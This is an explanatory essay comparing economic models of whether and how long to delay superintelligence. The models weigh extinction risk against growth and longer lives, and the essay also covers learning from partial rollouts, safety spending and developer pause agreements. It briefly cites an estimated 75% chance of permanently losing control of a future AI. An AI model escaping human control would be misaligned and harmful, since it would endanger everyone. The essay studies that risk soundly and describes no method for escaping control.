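In the model, the best delay is also longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives, and usually shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. A treatment for aging that didn't depend on superintelligence would make waiting far less deadly. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill gains little from a launch in 20 years, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer one.

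Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive then, because researchers could study the actual system. The plan depends on developers being able to stop when the rewards for continuing are greatest, and Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only months apart. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, rejects the case for acceleration more strongly. He is 58 and so has less time to wait than most people, but he finds the position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

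### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have asked how much danger people should accept to become richer. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the 10% gain is worth it. If the risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain, so people should stop using the AI immediately.

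People value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point the growth stops being worth the risk of extinction. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

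In the second case, well-being has an upper limit. The average American is at 6 on Jones's scale, and infinite wealth could raise that only to 7. This gain is too small to justify much risk, especially since ordinary growth would provide part of it anyway.

A longer life doesn't lose its value the way a second house does. Jones shows this in another model, where people decide once whether to use AI and face the whole risk of extinction immediately. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

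| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (each doubling adds half as much) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

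In the lower two rows, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Jones assumes that halving it would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a person who could live twice as long can rationally take a much larger risk than one who would only get richer.

In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, much as Bostrom argued in 2003. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. It rises this much because the model compares using AI with never using it. If people could wait and use a safer system later, most of those generations would get their longer lives anyway.

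These thresholds are therefore a poor guide to a temporary pause, as Jones recognizes, since it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. By the same equations, postponing 10% growth by a year reduces total well-being by only about 0.2% in the middle row of the table, so a one-year delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.7 points. Both figures assume that the initial risk is small, and they are lower if it is large. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses for safety work to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses were worthwhile.

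In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also found a case for caution. They studied AI that could do every economically valuable job better than people. They found that someone acting for all of humanity, with a realistic dislike of risk, should pay a great deal to make such AI safer, and might do best not to build it at all if some risk of extinction would always remain. That last conclusion can reverse only if well-being can rise without limit.

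Funding safety research may reduce the danger from AI with less sacrifice than delaying AI would. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones (2025) uses this reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and concludes that spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the cases he considered, even when he gives no weight to future generations. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. But money can replace a delay only if researchers can use it quickly enough.

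### Does waiting teach anything?

A delay can also help people find out whether the danger is real. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each industry chooses when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. Waiting has option value because the new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to go back.

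In their example, the chance of an eventual disaster is 20%, and a disaster that does come takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still coming falls with each year that passes without it, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster per year than the old one.

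If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth can justify slower adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A fast-growing technology also has most of its benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth favors faster adoption.

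These decades are a weak guide to AI policy because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so industries that wait give up almost nothing at first. A company that could already do twice as much work with AI would lose far more by waiting. The model also supports limits on the riskiest uses more than it supports a general pause, because safer industries start using the technology earlier.

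Its most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but they can't easily find out there how AI will change schools after millions of students have used it for years. If harm shows only in use, people learn nothing from a delay and should start using the technology sooner.

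Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per year for two years but might also do damage of 4 per year. If people learned nothing during that time, they should use it only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. Suppose instead that a year of full use would reveal any damage and people could then stop. They would gain 2 if the technology was harmless and lose a net 3 if it wasn't, so it would be worth trying if the chance of harm was below 40%. If they couldn't stop, the limit would still be 25%, because discovering the damage wouldn't help them.

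A partial rollout can be better than either a full one or none. Suppose the chance of harm is 27%, nobody can stop using the technology once they start, and the chance of noticing the damage in the first year equals the share of people using it. Giving it to everyone immediately loses 0.16 on average. Giving it to 45% of people, and to the rest only if no damage appears, gains about 0.08. OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2, but it released progressively larger versions of the model rather than gradually adding users.

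Gans's argument is strong for misinformation, job losses or cheating in schools, where people can see the damage and respond. It fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. Gans also finds, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, that making companies pay for harm afterward often works better than restricting them beforehand, but nobody could sue after an extinction. People could still learn about dangerous systems by using weaker ones, as long as the two behave similarly.

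### What would developers do with the time?

Delay makes AI safer only if someone uses the time well. How that time is used is the central question in the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. If the company paused and used all its computing power to serve customers, its current models would remain a danger for longer and the next one would be no safer.

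Gan takes most of his figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of it. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the company stopped, so Gan allows a delay of up to 12 months. He also requires the monthly risk to stay near 1%.

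The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months to meet the limit. It has 30 months, but it also needs some of its computing power to build the model. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

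The company can do both because computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes computing power quadruples in a year. A company that spent the first year on safety could then develop its models on the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers would get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

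A drop of 67 points for a year's delay is about 90 times the 0.75 points needed to break even in present lives. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and 75% is a pessimistic starting point. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. If the same plan cut a 10% risk in the same proportion, it would remove about nine points, which is still about 12 times the reduction needed to break even.

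A second year of delay might help less than the first, because growing computing power also makes a long pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed between a leading developer and a rival. If the rival broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. After both sides had complied for two years, it would need less than six, because everyone would have more computing power to restart with. The temptation to cheat would grow, and inspectors would have less time to respond.

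### Why the models disagree

| Model | Whose welfare counts | Does delay reduce the risk? | Does waiting teach anything? | Are benefits lost or postponed? | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Everyone who could ever live | Yes, if people use it for safety | Not included | Postponed, for a tiny share of the time available | Future lives count as much as present ones |
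| Bostrom, 2026 | People alive today | Yes, at a rate that varies by case | Only in the version with safety tests | Lost for people who die waiting | Success would let people live for about 1,400 years |
| Jones, 2023 | Present and future people | Not included | No | Lost, because the alternative is never to use AI | Extra consumption loses value, but extra years of life don't |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Present and future people, with later benefits counting less | Yes, because fewer industries are exposed | Yes, even if nobody uses the technology | Postponed | Some damage is irreversible, and time reveals the danger |
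| Gans | Society as a whole, over two periods | Only if people learn of the harm before using AI | Only if laboratories can find the harm | Postponed, or lost if nobody learns enough to start | Some harms appear only in use |
| Gan | Customers, with the risk counted separately | Yes, if developers do safety research | No, but research makes later models safer | Partly lost and partly postponed | Safety research is productive enough |

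The answers differ most depending on whose welfare counts. To break even, a one-year delay must cut the risk of extinction by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point in *Astronomical Waste*, by 0.2 to 0.7 points in the middle row of Jones's table, and by about 2.4 points in Bostrom's 2026 model when the risk is small. If the 2026 model used the actual death rate, its figure would fall to about 0.7 points. Someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who gives future generations some weight could therefore both support a one-year delay that cut the risk by one point.

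They would be more likely to disagree about a delay of 20 years. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 15 percentage points to save as many present lives as it lost, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%. Someone who gave future generations full weight could still support the delay if it reduced the risk by one point, as long as other dangers were unlikely to destroy humanity in the meantime.
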